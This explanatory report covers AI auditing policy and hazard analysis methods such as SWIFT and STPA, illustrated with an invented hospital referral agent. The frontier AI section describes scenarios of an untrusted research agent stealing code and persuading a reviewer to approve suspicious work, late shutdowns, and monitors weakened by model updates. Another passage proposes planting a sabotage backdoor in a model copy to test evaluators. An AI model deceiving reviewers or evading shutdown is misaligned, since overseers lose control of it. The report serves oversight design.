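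### The argument over licensed verifiers

Licensed private verifiers have attracted more attention from American lawmakers than any other design. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance non-profit Fathom, argued for them in the online publication Transformer, and Scholl replied there. As Scholl describes the proposal, the government would set a level of safety and license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check whether developers reach it. Developers that chose to take part would need a certificate from an IVO and would receive partial protection from some lawsuits in return. An IVO that failed to secure the required level of safety could lose its licence.

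Freedman mainly argues that this would separate factual questions from political ones. Elected officials would decide how much risk the public should bear, and specialists would find out how much risk a system poses. The proposal also relies on competition between IVOs to improve the science of testing. This is attractive because testing methods change faster than legislatures can rewrite laws, and a private organisation can hire a specialist more quickly than a government department.

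Scholl doubts that anyone can separate facts from politics so neatly. He gives the example of vaccines, which are safe but still politically disputed. His warning is fair, but it applies at least as much to a government tester, because a new administration can replace its director.

His economic objection is stronger. The credit rating agencies also had government approval, and they still competed to please the banks. A developer choosing between two licensed IVOs would have good reason to prefer the faster and cheaper one, as long as both could issue the certificate. In many markets buyers would object to lax checks, because nobody wants a building that is likely to burn down. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people other than the customer, so some customers might see minimal safety checks as a sign that the company concentrates on useful features.

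When developers choose their own IVOs, the IVOs compete to be lenient. One remedy is to assign them at random, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. Scholl replies that this would remove the competition that the proposal relies on for innovation, because IVOs would have no customers to compete for.

The Gujarat trial suggests a way out of this dilemma. The auditors could not compete for clients, but in the second year they could earn more by measuring accurately. A government could assign IVOs to developers, then pay more or give more work to the IVOs whose findings later proved correct. IVOs would then compete to find faults. This would weaken Scholl's objection considerably, but only if someone could tell which findings were correct.

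### Checking the auditors' work

An "auditor of auditors" is a body that examines whether auditors do their job properly and can punish those who do not. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created one for American accountants, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This non-profit corporation decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors' work and sets fines. Congress did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported such a rule. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and the board inspects a selection of the audits.

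The board's staff estimated that in about 46 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor had gathered too little evidence to support some part of its opinion. That figure overstates how common such failures are, because inspectors look for risky audits, and it does not mean that the companies' accounts were wrong. But the auditors were qualified and knew they might be inspected, so it would be optimistic to assume that AI auditors will work carefully without any inspection.

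An inspector of AI auditors could copy the re-checks in Gujarat by giving a second team the same model and asking it to repeat some of the tests. This might be easier than re-checking a factory in one respect, because a saved version of a model stays the same, whereas wastewater changes from day to day. The developer would have to keep that version and give both teams the same access. If the teams disagreed, the inspector would still have to find out whether one had been careless or had asked different questions.

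Another method would test the evaluators' skill directly. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and waits to see whether the monitor reports it. For AI, an inspector could have someone train a hidden fault into a copy of a model, such as a tendency to sabotage one kind of code, and then give the copy to an evaluator. The inspector would know what the fault was, and so could judge which evaluators deserve more work. However, evaluators who are good at finding planted faults may be worse at finding natural ones, and the test cannot include faults that nobody has thought of.

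It also matters who re-checks the audits. The engineering colleges that did this in Gujarat held a different class of certificate and could not audit the plants in the trial, so they could not win business by criticising the auditors. AI evaluators are so few that they might have to review one another, and METR might hesitate to criticise Apollo Research severely if Apollo would review METR the next year. Staff at a government institute would be a better choice, provided they did not compete for the same assignments.

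Somebody then has to check the inspector, and adding more layers of inspection would not solve this problem. Publishing the auditors' methods and the results of re-checks would let people outside the system spot a weak inspector. Siegel-Singh similarly wants evaluators to share their results so that others in the field can judge their quality.

### What the law requires of auditors

Illinois has gone furthest in the United States. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) goes beyond the laws in California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, after it passed the state House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5. The Act applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year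 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The first audits are due to begin in January 2028, or within 90 days of a company crossing the threshold if that is later.

The auditor must have proven expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the law gives auditors access to all the material they need, as long as they follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. This would improve on the access many invited evaluators have had. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, though it cannot make the payment depend on the result.

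A ban on paying for results prevents only the most direct pressure on auditors. A developer that dislikes an audit can pay the agreed fee and hire a different auditor the next year, as the plants in Gujarat could. The penalties are also small. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, so a fine might cost a developer little more than a thorough audit. The damage to its reputation would probably be worse than the fine, because the law also sets rules for publishing the audit's results.

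The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer substantially complies with the act and whether its internal controls work, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Much of the act concerns a safety framework that the developer writes itself, so an auditor could find full compliance at a company with weak rules, just as an internal auditor could after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Even so, Cooley (2026) sees the law as part of a broader shift from asking companies to document their risk management processes to making them demonstrate that those processes work.

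California has started to regulate auditors before requiring developers to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to publish, by January 2028, criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the developer's control. It must also create procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example over a false statement in an audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence.

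An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from the developer it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the findings. Developers do not have to hire one. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Freedman's organisation as the source of the bill, but the final law does not contain the legal protection that Scholl describes. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not settle the case. This avoids the danger that a lenient certificate could shield a careless company, but it also gives developers much less incentive to take part. In Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, roughly three in ten plants still filed no report in a given year, and the dirtiest plants seem to have been among them. A voluntary scheme is likely to attract mainly developers that expect to pass.

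Legislators also dropped a planned standards commission. In the version described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have written minimum standards and more demanding ones for developers that wanted to exceed them. The final law instead requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know what a test can realistically measure, but their employers will benefit if the standards are easy to meet.

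The second California law, AB 1405, covers audits that companies undergo to show they comply with state law. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may carry out these audits from January 2029. They may not audit a company if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not discuss a job with the company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have made auditors wait a year before joining a company they had audited, but the summary of the final law does not include this rule. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

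Judging by the text of SB 813 and the summary of AB 1405, neither California law provides for the routine re-checks that Gujarat used. The agency can act when someone complains, but a lenient audit rarely produces a complaint, because the auditor and the developer are content with it and nobody else has seen the evidence. Re-checking a sample of audits would add to the cost of running the register. The state agency estimated in 2025 that an earlier version of the register alone would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

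The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it have an easier way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early and cannot find anyone qualified. If they cannot find anyone, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. This second exemption is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it lets the shortage weaken the obligation as well as the audits, and it gives reluctant developers a reason not to search very hard.

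The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also calls for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, but no court can enforce the accord. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. That displeasure could matter a great deal to a government contractor, but it depends on who is president.

Federal law may eventually replace some of these arrangements. A bipartisan draft bill from two members of Congress would have the federal government license IVOs and require large developers to hire them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois can accept compliance with federal audit rules in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict.

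People who favour outside checks disagree about how much a legal requirement would achieve. Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will commission tests for show unless strong laws prevent it. O'Shaughnessy replies that organisations assessed only because the law demands it tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to persuade them to make deeper changes. Both are probably right about different companies. A requirement would do most to change developers that would otherwise have no audit, while those that already welcome evaluators might start to treat them as a formality. Legislators could reduce this risk by setting a minimum and letting evaluators investigate beyond it.

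Newsom has also asked a group of experts to advise, by November 2026, on whether California should require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. Requiring evaluators would stop a developer from shutting them out altogether. But if the developer could still choose which evaluators to admit, those evaluators would still have reason to worry about being invited back.

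## How is a "what if" analysis done?

"What if" analysis can produce a list of possible failures. An evaluator who gains access to an AI company can use the list to decide what to look for, and people planning a new system can use it to decide what to guard against before there is anything to test. The methods are easiest to follow on a small system.

In this invented example, a hospital plans to use an AI agent to handle the letters in which family doctors refer patients to specialists. About 200 letters arrive each day, and booking clerks currently read every one. The agent would read each letter, choose a clinic and decide whether the patient is urgent (to be seen within two weeks) or routine (within four months). It would then book a slot in the hospital's booking system and text the date to the patient. It would pass any letter it is unsure about to a clerk. A software company built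 the agent, and the hospital wants to start using it in three months.

### Preparing a SWIFT session

The Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT) combines brainstorming with a checklist. Engineers developed it for chemical plants as a quicker alternative to the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which works through a plant item by item. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT* guide explains how to run a session.

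The team first agrees on the *scope*, meaning which parts of the system it will examine and what each is supposed to do. The hospital needs patients to be seen, so the team extends the scope beyond the agent's own work, which runs from opening a letter to booking a slot, to the moment the patient arrives at the clinic. The scope then includes the booking system, the text messages and the clerk, but not whether the family doctor was right to refer the patient. The team then divides the process into steps to discuss one at a time. The guide recommends smaller steps if the system is very complex or a failure could kill several people.

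The Ministry of Defence recommends four to eight *participants*, including a leader and a recorder. Alan Card, a consultant who has written about SWIFT, says in Relias Media's *A new way to figure out what went wrong* that the team should include members of every group that uses the process. The hospital therefore invites a booking clerk, a family doctor, a clinic nurse, a patient, one of its own IT engineers and an engineer from the software company. The clerk knows that some doctors write three-line letters, and the company's engineer knows how the agent handles a letter with a missing page. The leader comes from another department, because someone from the software company would have an interest in keeping the list short. The leader may join the discussion but should not dominate it.

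*Guidewords* are short prompts that help the team think of different kinds of failure. *Structured What-If Technique as a Risk Assessment Tool*, a guide for quality managers, suggests prompts such as wrong person, wrong place, wrong time, wrong amount and failure of detection. *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services* advises teams to consider whether the suggested guidewords suit their service and whether guidewords from other fields would help. The hospital team adds "changed system" because the software company can replace the model behind the agent overnight.

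The leader also prepares a longer checklist from laws, standards and reports of past accidents, but the Ministry of Defence recommends consulting it only after the team has run out of ideas. People who see a checklist too early may work through it without thinking for themselves.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes a real session on a similar process. Three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer spent two hours examining a London service for patients who take the blood thinner warfarin. The facilitators followed a diagram of the service's tasks. When they reached the step where staff obtain a clinic's patient list, they asked, "What if the patient list was not obtained", and then what effect that would have.

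### Filling in the worksheet

The leader takes one guideword at a time. The team calls out as many questions as it can before answering any, because a long debate about one question could make people forget the next. The recorder then reads each question back. The team works out the consequences, lists the existing safeguards and decides whether they are good enough. If they are not, the team recommends an action.

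Under "wrong time", the clerk asks what would happen if the agent treated an urgent letter as routine. The patient could wait four months instead of two weeks, and a cancer could spread in the meantime. As a safeguard, a clerk already reads the letters the agent is unsure about. The nurse points out that this will not catch a mistake the agent makes confidently. The team therefore recommends that a clerk also read a random sample of the other letters, and the booking manager agrees to arrange it.

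After two hours the worksheet includes the following rows. Each rating multiplies severity by likelihood, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Guideword | What if...? | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Rating | Action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong time | The agent treats an urgent letter as routine | Treatment starts months late | A clerk reads letters the agent is unsure about | 5 × 3 = 15 | A clerk also reads a random sample of the other letters | Booking manager |
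| Wrong place | The agent chooses a clinic that does not treat the condition | The patient makes a wasted trip and has to wait again | Nurses check the clinic list the day before | 3 × 4 = 12 | Nurses check the list a week ahead | Head nurse |
| Wrong information | The agent underestimates the urgency of patients whose doctors write short letters | Some doctors' patients get late diagnoses, and nobody notices the pattern for years | None | 5 × 2 = 10 | Compare waiting times and later diagnoses between doctors' practices | Medical director |
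| Changed system | The software company updates the model, and it marks far more patients as urgent | Urgent clinics fill up, and the sickest patients wait longer | The company announces updates | 4 × 2 = 8 | Test each update on 500 old letters before accepting it | IT manager |
| Failed communication | The patient does not see the text message | She misses the appointment, and the slot goes to waste | The booking system releases a slot if the patient does not confirm it within three days | 2 × 4 = 8 | Send a second message by post | Booking manager |
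| Wrong person | The agent books the appointment for someone with the same name | One patient goes unseen, and another makes a needless visit | The agent checks the date of birth | 4 × 1 = 4 | The agent also checks the patient's health number | IT manager |

The row about short letters describes a failure that might go unnoticed for years. A three-line letter can concern a very sick patient, but an agent that treats detail as a sign of urgency would give her a later date. Her wait would be normal for a routine patient, so she would have no reason to complain. The pattern would appear only when someone compared records of late diagnoses across many practices. The team could write this row because the clerk knew how much the letters vary. An engineer who had tested the agent only on well-written letters might never have thought of it.

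The Ministry of Defence advises teams to describe the weakness and what a solution must achieve, but to let the designers choose the solution. For the urgent letters, the team could ask for a way to find the agent's confident mistakes. A clerk could check a random sample, but the IT engineer may think of a better way. The hospital's managers then have to rank the recommendations and track them to completion.

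SWIFT depends heavily on what the participants know. The Ministry of Defence also warns that oversights in a finished analysis are hard to detect, because the analysis has no formal structure to check it against. An independent reviewer can judge the worksheet's six rows but cannot easily tell if a seventh is missing. She can at least check who attended, and she has good reason to send the worksheet back if no clerk or patient did.

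### How a guess can change the ranking

The Ministry of Defence notes that most "what if" reviews produce no numbers unless the team adds a scoring method. Potts and colleagues used one in a second workshop on the warfarin service. Participants rated how likely each failure was, from rare (1) to almost certain (5), and how severe its effects would be, from none (1) to catastrophic (5). They looked up each pair of scores in a risk matrix, a table that gave a colour from green to red. The hospital team uses the same two scales but multiplies the scores.

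Suppose the hospital can afford either the action for wrong clinics or the one for short letters this year. Choosing the wrong clinic has a severity of 3 and a likelihood of 4, which multiply to 12. Underestimating short letters has a severity of 5 and a likelihood of 2, which multiply to 10. The hospital would therefore deal with the wrong clinics first.

However, the team has much better evidence for one of these likelihoods than for the other. In a trial run, the nurses saw the agent choose the wrong clinic several times, so they are fairly confident in the likelihood of 4. Nobody has checked how the agent treats short letters, so the team had to guess. The company's engineer suggested a likelihood of 1, the clerk suggested 3, and they compromised on 2. If the clerk is right, the score rises from 10 to 15 and the short letters move to the top of the ranking.

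The team should therefore record the range, from 5 to 15, as well as the compromise. A wide range for a severe harm is a reason to find out more before spending money on either action. The hospital could give the agent 300 short, old letters that specialists had judged urgent, and count how many it marks as routine.

Even if the agent makes no mistakes in the test, the risk is not zero. When a test finds no failures, statisticians often estimate the highest plausible failure rate by dividing three by the number of trials. Here, that gives an upper limit of about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, if 20 short, urgent letters arrive each day, the agent could misjudge one every five days. The limit applies only if the old letters resemble the ones that doctors will send next year.

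Multiplying severity by likelihood can mislead even when the team knows the likelihoods. Severity scores only rank outcomes, so a catastrophe that scores 5 may be far more than two and a half times as bad as a minor harm that scores 2. Yet a rare catastrophe (5 × 1) totals 5, while a likely but minor harm (2 × 4) totals 8. Teams should therefore discuss every row with the highest severity, whatever its total.

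### What STPA finds that the worksheet missed

The worksheet mostly covers what happens if one step goes wrong. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start from the harm and examine how the people and machines that control a system could allow it, even if every part works as designed.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 shows why this matters. Every part met its specification, but nobody had noticed what the parts would do together. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, explains that the spacecraft's legs unfolded during its descent, as planned, and that sensors in its feet picked up the vibration and sent a brief signal to the computer. The computer was programmed to treat such a signal as a landing, so it shut down the engines, and the lander hit the surface at about 80 kilometres per hour.

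STPA has four steps. In the first, the hospital decides which *losses* it wants to prevent. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system. The hospital chooses harm to a patient from late care, and wasted clinic time. It then identifies the *hazards* that could lead to these losses. Each hazard should be something the designers can control. For example, engineers at a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not the wind. The hospital cannot control how fast a tumour grows, so it defines the hazard as a referred patient having no appointment and nobody trying to arrange one. It then reverses the hazard to get a design rule that a referred patient must have either an appointment or someone arranging one until a specialist has seen her.

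The second step is to draw the *control loops*. In each loop, a controller acts on something and receives feedback about the result. The agent can book a slot and can close a referral, which removes the patient from the list of outstanding work. Its feedback is the booking system's confirmation that the slot is taken. The clerk can correct the agent, but she sees only the letters it passes to her. The booking system is also a controller, because it automatically releases unconfirmed slots.

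In the third step, the team looks for *unsafe control actions* by taking each action and asking how it could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four possibilities, which the team applies to closing a referral:

- The controller does not act when it should. The agent leaves a referral open after the patient has been seen, and she gets a second appointment that she doesn't need.
- The controller acts when it should not. The agent closes a referral for a patient who has no appointment.
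- The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order. The agent closes the referral when it books the slot, before the patient has confirmed.
- The action stops too soon or lasts too long. This does not apply to closing a referral, which happens in an instant, but it would apply if a manager paused the agent and restarted it before anyone had fixed the fault.

The fourth step is to write *causal scenarios* that explain why an unsafe action might happen. The team asks why the agent would close a referral too early, and the company's engineer explains that it was designed to close a referral once it has booked a slot. If the patient does not see the text message, the booking system releases her slot three days later. The designers never arranged for the system to notify the agent, so the referral stays closed. The clerk doesn't know about the patient either, because the agent was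 sure about her letter. The patient assumes the hospital is busy and keeps waiting.

The agent and the booking system have both worked as designed, and the clerk has done her job, but the patient has disappeared from every list. The SWIFT worksheet already covered the unseen text message. The team rated its severity at only 2 because they assumed that someone would offer the patient another date, and they listed the release of unconfirmed slots as a safeguard. Releasing the slots prevents waste, but it also helps create the more serious hazard. If the lost patient has cancer, the severity should be 5. The hospital can fix the design by keeping each referral open until a specialist has seen the patient and alerting a clerk whenever the booking system releases a slot.

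A sharp participant could have found this problem in the SWIFT session by asking what happens to the patient after her slot is released. STPA makes the question harder to miss, because the team has to examine every action of every controller. It also leaves a record that traces each scenario back to a hazard and a loss, so a reviewer can see if the team skipped an action. But somebody still has to know that the booking system releases slots. If the team leaves this out of its diagram, it will probably miss the problem with STPA too.

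### Two other methods

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team works out how each part or step could fail and what would happen if it did. The UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* guide traces the method to a United States military procedure of 1949, and NASA used it in the Apollo programme. In the hospital, the team would list the ways the text service could fail, such as sending nothing, sending the message twice or using an old number. They would then rate each failure and look for its causes. This method examines equipment thoroughly, but it could miss the lost patient because neither the agent nor the booking system failed.

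Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, distinguish unreliable parts from unsafe systems. A text service that often sends messages twice is unreliable but does little harm, while the agent and the booking system together are very reliable but could kill someone.

FMEA also takes longer than SWIFT. Potts and colleagues allowed six hours for the healthcare version of FMEA and two for SWIFT. *Beyond FMEA*, a 2012 article by Card and two colleagues, suggests using SWIFT first so that analysts can concentrate FMEA on the parts that need it.

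In a *pre-mortem*, a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method. After the team has heard the plan, the leader announces that a year has passed and the project was a disaster. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons, alone and in silence. They then take turns reading out one reason each until the leader has recorded them all. The project's manager uses the list to improve the plan.

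People can raise doubts without seeming disloyal because the exercise assumes that the plan has failed. The hospital's clerk might write that the agent was right so often that she stopped carefully reading the letters it was unsure about. She might not have said this in front of her manager if asked whether the plan was sound. A pre-mortem takes less than an hour, but it doesn't require the team to cover every step. It would work well at the start of the hospital's project, before the team becomes attached to a design.

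### STPA applied to frontier AI

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that frontier developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but did not describe a systematic way to identify hazards. He tried STPA on an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and can read the company's confidential code. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, and the loss to prevent is theft of the code.

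One control action Mylius examined was shutting the agent down. Staff might fail to do this during a theft, do it when nothing was wrong, do it too late, or keep the agent off longer than necessary. He then asked why a shutdown might come too late. The company might be in a hurry to finish important research, security staff might lack the authority to insist, and the people in charge might believe closer monitoring was enough. In another of his scenarios, the agent persuades a human reviewer to approve suspicious work.

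The late-shutdown scenario resembles OpenAI's response to the June 2026 alert, although it is unclear whether any of the causes Mylius listed were involved. It is also easy to predict in general terms that someone will stop a dangerous system too late. The prediction becomes useful once a company decides who can stop a run and on what evidence. Doing an STPA would have led OpenAI to ask both questions in advance.

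Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same problems. He worked from a published sketch of a safety argument and had no access to a developer's working system. To indicate the effort involved, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects that had probably contributed to at least four major service failures. The result is encouraging, but the pilot concerned the reliability of online services, and one of the two people who reported it also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. Mylius sensibly proposes that each developer start with a small pilot in which one or two people analyse a single threat, compare their findings with what the company already knew and record how long the work took.

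Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined a coding agent at a typical frontier developer, reconstructed from public documents. They found two main causes of a late shutdown. Staff might recognise the danger but have to wait for approval, or the warning might sit in a queue before anyone saw it. In either case, the company would fail to stop the agent in time despite having a working stop command.

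Researchers also used a related method, designed for early plans, to study the published safety frameworks. The frameworks described a power to pause or restrict a system without naming anyone who held it, though they did name someone who could expand a system's use before an audit was complete. The companies may have assigned the power to pause or restrict internally without saying so. An outside evaluator could check quickly by asking who can restrict the system tonight and then phoning that person.

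Carlucci and colleagues used a third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to examine how ordinary variations in people's work could combine to cause harm even when nothing fails. For example, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code may confirm the explanation without judging the code independently. The hospital's clerk could have the same problem if the agent showed her its own summary above each letter. Monitoring can also become unsuitable as soon as a company replaces a model, because staff tuned the monitoring to the previous one. Because FRAM is meant to study how people actually work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only public descriptions, they present these patterns as possibilities that developers should check.

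Researchers disagree about whether to score such risks. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommend risk matrices for setting priorities but only encourage using STPA. Carlucci and colleagues refused to rank their findings because, without data on how often things go wrong, the numbers would seem more precise than they were. Each position makes sense for different people. An outsider working from public documents has little basis for estimating likelihood, but a developer can count its own false alarms, late responses and near misses. Even the developer would be guessing about events that have never happened, so it could rank those by severity alone and record what evidence would change the ranking.

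### Using language models to draft the list

A thorough analysis can produce hundreds of combinations of actions and possible failures, and experts' time is expensive, so researchers have tried using language models for part of the work. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) cites trials on STPA, FMEA and HAZOP. Mylius expects language models to be better suited to systematic methods than to open discussion, because systematic methods divide the work into small tasks and leave a record that people can check. But he cites a 2025 review that called such uses experimental pending more evidence that they are valid.

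Carlucci and colleagues had one language model suggest scenarios for each unsafe action and another sort the suggestions into groups. They caution that using the models may have influenced which scenarios they considered and does not guarantee full coverage. They therefore describe their results as candidates for further study.

In the hospital example, a model could quickly suggest that the agent might confuse two patients or misread a date. It would be less likely to suggest that a patient could be lost unless someone had told it that the booking system releases slots after three days and that the agent closes referrals when it books. The people who know such details may not realise that they matter, and a conversation between a clerk and an engineer is a good way to uncover them. The hospital might skip that conversation if it already had a long, fluent list from a model.

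People may also check a model's list less carefully than one they wrote themselves. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), which examines the limits of AI assistance in safety engineering, cites earlier research on complacency among people who use automation. The team can apply the Ministry of Defence's advice about checklists by writing its own questions first and consulting the model afterwards, so that the model can add to the team's ideas without replacing them. The hospital should also avoid using the same model that runs its agent, since it could overlook the same problems as the agent.

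The drafting tool can have hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), from Iowa State University, applied STPA to a tool that uses language models to analyse hazards. It found that the tool might fail to log a request to the model, or might email a report before errors were resolved. Someone could also steer the analysis by tampering with the description of the system. A hospital manager who received such a report could not easily tell that anything was wrong with it. At a minimum, the tool should record which model produced each row and which person accepted or rejected it.

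### Turning a scenario into oversight

A worksheet protects people only if someone uses it to check the system and stop it when necessary. Leveson and Thomas suggest using scenarios to design tests and to choose early indicators of growing risk. The hospital also needs to decide in advance when it will stop the agent and who will do it. The hospital could make the following arrangements for the patient who disappears from every list.

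The hospital runs the *test* before it starts using the agent. Staff create a fictional urgent patient, let the agent book her an appointment, and leave it unconfirmed. After three days, the booking system should release the slot, the referral should still be open, and a clerk should receive an alert. The hospital repeats the test whenever the software company updates the agent or anyone changes the booking system. An independent evaluator could run the test herself in less than a week without seeing the agent's code.

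The *warning sign* must be something staff can observe before a patient is harmed. Every morning, a simple program that does not depend on the agent compares the referrals received with the patients who have been seen or have a future appointment. Anyone who appears only among the referrals is missing. Complaints would be a poor warning sign, because the missing patients think they are still in the queue.

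The *stopping rule* states what the hospital will do if the warning sign appears. For example, if the comparison finds two urgent patients without an appointment in the same week, the agent stops handling urgent letters that day and clerks take over. Carlucci and colleagues write similar rules for AI developers. If a model's abilities exceed what its safeguards were designed for, the developer must notice the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The hospital should decide how many missed patients trigger the rule before it deploys the agent, because a manager who has already dismissed most of the booking staff will find reasons to delay stopping. It also has to keep enough clerks to take over the work.

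The *named owner* is the booking manager, with a deputy for when she is away. She receives the comparison each morning and can stop the agent without asking the software company or the finance director. If the rule requires her to stop it and she decides not to, she has to send her written reasons to the hospital's board that day.

The hospital needs the same arrangements for the short letters, but over a longer period. It can run the test on 300 old letters before it starts, but the most reliable warning sign, a difference in late diagnoses between doctors' practices, may take years to appear. By then, the medical director responsible for this risk and the clerk who thought of it may both have left. The hospital therefore has to assign the yearly comparison to whoever holds the director's post, and keep the agent's decisions and the original letters long enough for her successor to do the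 comparison.

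## How many problems do these methods find?

Testing a "what if" analysis means comparing the failures it predicted with those that occurred. Suppose the hospital with the booking agent locks away its worksheet on the day the agent starts work. A year later, the incident log contains 20 mistakes, and an outsider finds that the worksheet had predicted 13 of them, or 65 per cent.

Even this test would be imperfect. If the hospital prevents a failure because the team predicted it, the failure never appears in the log, and the team gets no credit for its most useful work. The log also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed or reported. Most of the available studies use even weaker comparisons, either between two teams' lists or between a new list and incidents from earlier years.

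### Two teams at one clinic

Potts and colleagues compared SWIFT with the healthcare version of FMEA at the London warfarin service, using two separate teams of five with the same mix of jobs. The same facilitators led both workshops on one day and worked from the same diagram. The SWIFT team listed 61 risks in two hours, and the FMEA team listed 72 in six.

Two of the researchers then matched the lists. The FMEA team had found 17 of the 61 SWIFT risks, partly covered another 11, and missed 33. Of the 72 FMEA risks, 42 had no match on the SWIFT list. The SWIFT team had fully identified none of the 12 risks that the FMEA team rated highest and wanted to analyse further. Seven of those 12 were missing from its list altogether, including recording the wrong dose and failing to make sure that the patient understands a new dose.

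The researchers used the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many risks both teams had missed, much as ecologists estimate how many animals live in a forest from how often they catch the same one twice. Counting partial matches as half, the FMEA team found 37 per cent of the SWIFT team's risks. If it also found about 37 per cent of all the risks in the service, its list of 72 would mean there were about 195 in total. The researchers used a slightly different formula and got 190. Together the teams had listed about 110 different risks, so about 80 would have been on neither list, and each team would have found only about a third of the total.

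This estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. In practice, both teams are likely to notice the obvious risks, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The shared diagram and facilitators would have had the same effect. The number of risks also depends on how finely a team divides them, so 190 is only a rough estimate.

The study cannot show which method is better, because only one team used each method and the FMEA team had three times as long. Potts and colleagues thought SWIFT less effective, partly because its participants said it had revealed no new hazards. But in the paper's table of answers, all five participants said that it had. The low overlap may also be due more to the people than to the methods. In an earlier study that Potts and colleagues cite, two groups used FMEA on the same process and identified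 few risks in common.

An overseer should therefore treat one team's list as a sample of the risks. If a developer sends her only one list, she cannot tell how much is missing. If two teams work separately and their lists overlap little, many risks probably remain to be found. A high overlap is less informative, because teams with similar training may miss the same things, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

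### How many known incidents the teams missed

Potts and colleagues also compared the workshops with what the service had already learned from investigating incidents, interviewing staff and holding board meetings. They described the differences but did not calculate what share of known incidents the teams had missed. Both lists largely omitted communication with family doctors and other services, which earlier investigations had found to be a key problem. Neither team mentioned hygiene, needle safety or mismatches between the electronic record and the patient's paper record. The FMEA team discussed whether patients understood their treatment but set the topic aside because it did not fit the procedure.

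Much of this is probably due to the diagram, which covered only work under the service's direct control. The most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, so a more diligent team using the same diagram might have missed them too.

Another British study, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), compared the types of failure two hospital teams had listed for a pair of antibiotics with 22 incidents from the previous three years. The teams had listed the type involved in 13 of the incidents. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most common kind of incident in the records.

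Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, found a similar gap in lung radiotherapy. Their team of seven listed 36 possible failures but missed 13 of the 38 incidents that staff had reported over two years. Gilmore and Rowbottom also cite a radiotherapy study by Yang and colleagues, in which the analysis missed 13 of 33 incidents. Across the three studies, the teams missed between 34 and 41 per cent of incidents.

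These results look better than the estimate from the warfarin clinic, probably because staff tend to report common problems that their colleagues have also seen. The antibiotic incidents had also happened before the teams did their analysis, so some members may have remembered them rather than foreseen them. A team analysing a new kind of AI system would have fewer past incidents to remember and might well miss more problems.

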